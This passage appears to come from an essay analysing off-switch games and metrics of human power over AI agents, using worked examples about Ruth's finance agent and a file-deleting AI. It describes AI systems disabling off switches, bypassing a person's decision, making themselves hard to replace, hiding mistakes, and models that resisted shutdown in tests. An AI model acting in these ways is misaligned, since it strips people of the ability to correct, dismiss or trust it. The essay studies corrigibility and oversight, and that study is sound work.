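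Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises with the action's true value. Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is large when the AI is unsure and she responds sensibly to what is at stake. The second term is the loss the AI would expect if she overruled it at random. An AI that is certain what she wants will wait only if she never makes mistakes.

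Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same formula would apply to Ruth if her agent became very confident about her finances and thought her careless. Designers can't solve this by making an AI less certain than its evidence warrants, because it would then serve people less well, and the loss grows as it has more options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the person's decision is the AI's only source of information in their model. If the AI could learn what the person wants another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

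### When the AI stops deferring

Later work has relaxed the off-switch game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats it as a game of incomplete information and allows for other kinds of belief and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that an earlier reformulation of this kind leaves out the AI's learning about the person's preferences, and restores it by modelling the problem as a signalling game.

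Neth gives two reasons why an AI might not defer even if it wants to do what is good for people. The first is that it might not value learning. More information never makes a decision worse on average for someone who maximises expected value and is certain to update her beliefs correctly, but an AI may not meet these conditions. For example, an AI designed to be especially careful about worst cases may avoid information that could mislead it. Perfect updating is also too hard to compute in general, and a sensible AI would know that it might update incorrectly.

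The second reason is that the AI might misread the person's answer. In the hotel example, suppose the assistant is fairly confident that Alice will like the hotel but sometimes mistakes "yes" for "no" or the reverse. Asking gains it only half a point over booking straight away, so it does better not to ask if it mishears more than about 1.2% of the time. In the less confident case, that threshold is about 31%.

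Neth adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these proofs. The game therefore doesn't directly explain why some models have resisted shutdown in tests.

The person in the original game also knows everything the AI knows, which is rarely true of delegators. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. The AI has code for the job and knows whether that code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

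| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, since she doesn't know which code the AI has. The average result is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. In that case the AI bypasses her for her own benefit, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

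Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a person who has all the information it has. When the person has only some of that information, giving them more can make the AI defer less often, and so can letting the two exchange a limited number of messages. Ruth's agent has far more information about sixty banks than she does, and she knows things about her plans that it doesn't. A better monthly report might improve their joint results and wouldn't harm them, but it wouldn't necessarily make the agent ask her more often.

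### Assuming that the AI may turn hostile

Heitzig and Potham suggest correcting their own metric by having the AI plan as if, at every step, there is a small chance that it will break down, or that it will become corrupted and start trying to reduce human power. The possibility of breakdown would give it a reason not to let people become too dependent on it, and the possibility of corruption would give it a reason to make sure they can get rid of it.

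The effect depends heavily on what people expect a failed AI to do. In Ruth's example, an agent that stopped serving her left her with one fixed outcome and a score of 0 bits. If it instead produced one of the 16 outcomes at random, regardless of what she wanted, her score would be −4 bits.

| Chance that the agent fails | She can revoke | She can't, and one fixed thing happens | She can't, and outcomes are random |
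|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.0 bits | 4.0 bits | 3.7 bits |
| 1% | 3.9 bits | 3.8 bits | 2.2 bits |
| 10% | 3.2 bits | 2.7 bits | −0.7 bits |

With random outcomes, an agent Ruth can't dismiss is better than none only if the chance of failure is below about 2.7%, instead of 47%. An actively hostile agent could be worse still. The correction makes revocation matter much more, but the designers have to choose a probability of failure that nobody knows. If they set it at 0.1%, the correction changes little. If they set it very high, the AI may avoid helping people in any way they could come to rely on.

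It also makes the value of revocation depend entirely on how likely the AI is to fail. Carter and Kramer would accept that, but on Pettit's view no probability would give the right answer.

The model with the two buttons also has a practical difficulty, because the AI controls whether the buttons work and a corrupted AI would presumably disable them. An AI that took this risk seriously would have to make itself unable to disable the buttons before anything went wrong.

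*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) rewards a working off switch separately instead of counting it as part of human power. The switch counts as working only if the AI would shut down when it waited for the person's answer and the answer was "off". This directly addresses an AI that disables the switch to keep being helpful. But it covers only one of Ruth's three powers. An agent could keep a perfect off switch while making itself so hard to replace that she could never risk shutting it down.

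### Counting only what would be left

A stricter correction would count only what a person could still do if the AI withdrew. Ruth would then have 1 bit with or without her agent. An AI built to increase this number would still have reason to help in ways that last, such as unlocking a door, teaching her to read an insurance policy or paying off a debt. It would also have reason to help her keep her skills, since the number would fall as she forgot how to do her paperwork.

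But it would have no reason to search sixty banks every night, because that help stops when the agent stops. The correction treats all continuing help as worthless, including help Ruth could easily get elsewhere, such as by hiring a van with a piano lift.

A milder version would count what she could do if this agent withdrew and she were free to hire another. Her score would then be close to 4 bits in a competitive market and 1 bit if no other agent could do the work. This measures exit well, but it doesn't measure whether she can dismiss the agent she has. If the agent held her only passwords and refused to leave, her score would still include everything she could do if it were gone.

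### Discounting for the cost of leaving

The last correction would reduce Ruth's credit for what her agent adds according to how much it would cost her to withdraw. The agent adds 3 bits to the 1 she has alone. She would get credit for all 3 if leaving were free and an equal rival were available, and for none if leaving would ruin her. In the earlier case, where she could count on £600 of a £1,000 service, she might get credit for 60% of the 3 bits, for a total of 2.8 bits.

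This is closest to the weak form of the thesis, in which ownership comes in degrees. An AI built to increase the number would have reason to help Ruth and to make itself easy to leave, for example by writing down why it arranged her insurance as it did.

The main difficulty is the conversion from pounds to bits. Neither measure gives a reason to equate a 60% share of the money with 60% of the bits, and a different rule could produce an AI that put much more or much less weight on letting people leave. The discount may also count the same cost twice, because the risk-averse score already reflects what Ruth would have left if the agent failed, and having to pay to leave would reduce that. Someone who cares only about probabilities would consider the second deduction a mistake, but someone who objects to dependence itself would want it.

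The discount also penalises people who bind themselves on purpose, as Ruth might do to bargain for a piano. A designer could make an exception for short bindings she chose herself, but the AI would then have to judge which bindings she had really chosen. An agent could also make itself easy for Ruth to leave while hiding its mistakes from her, and so get full credit for power she would never think of taking back.
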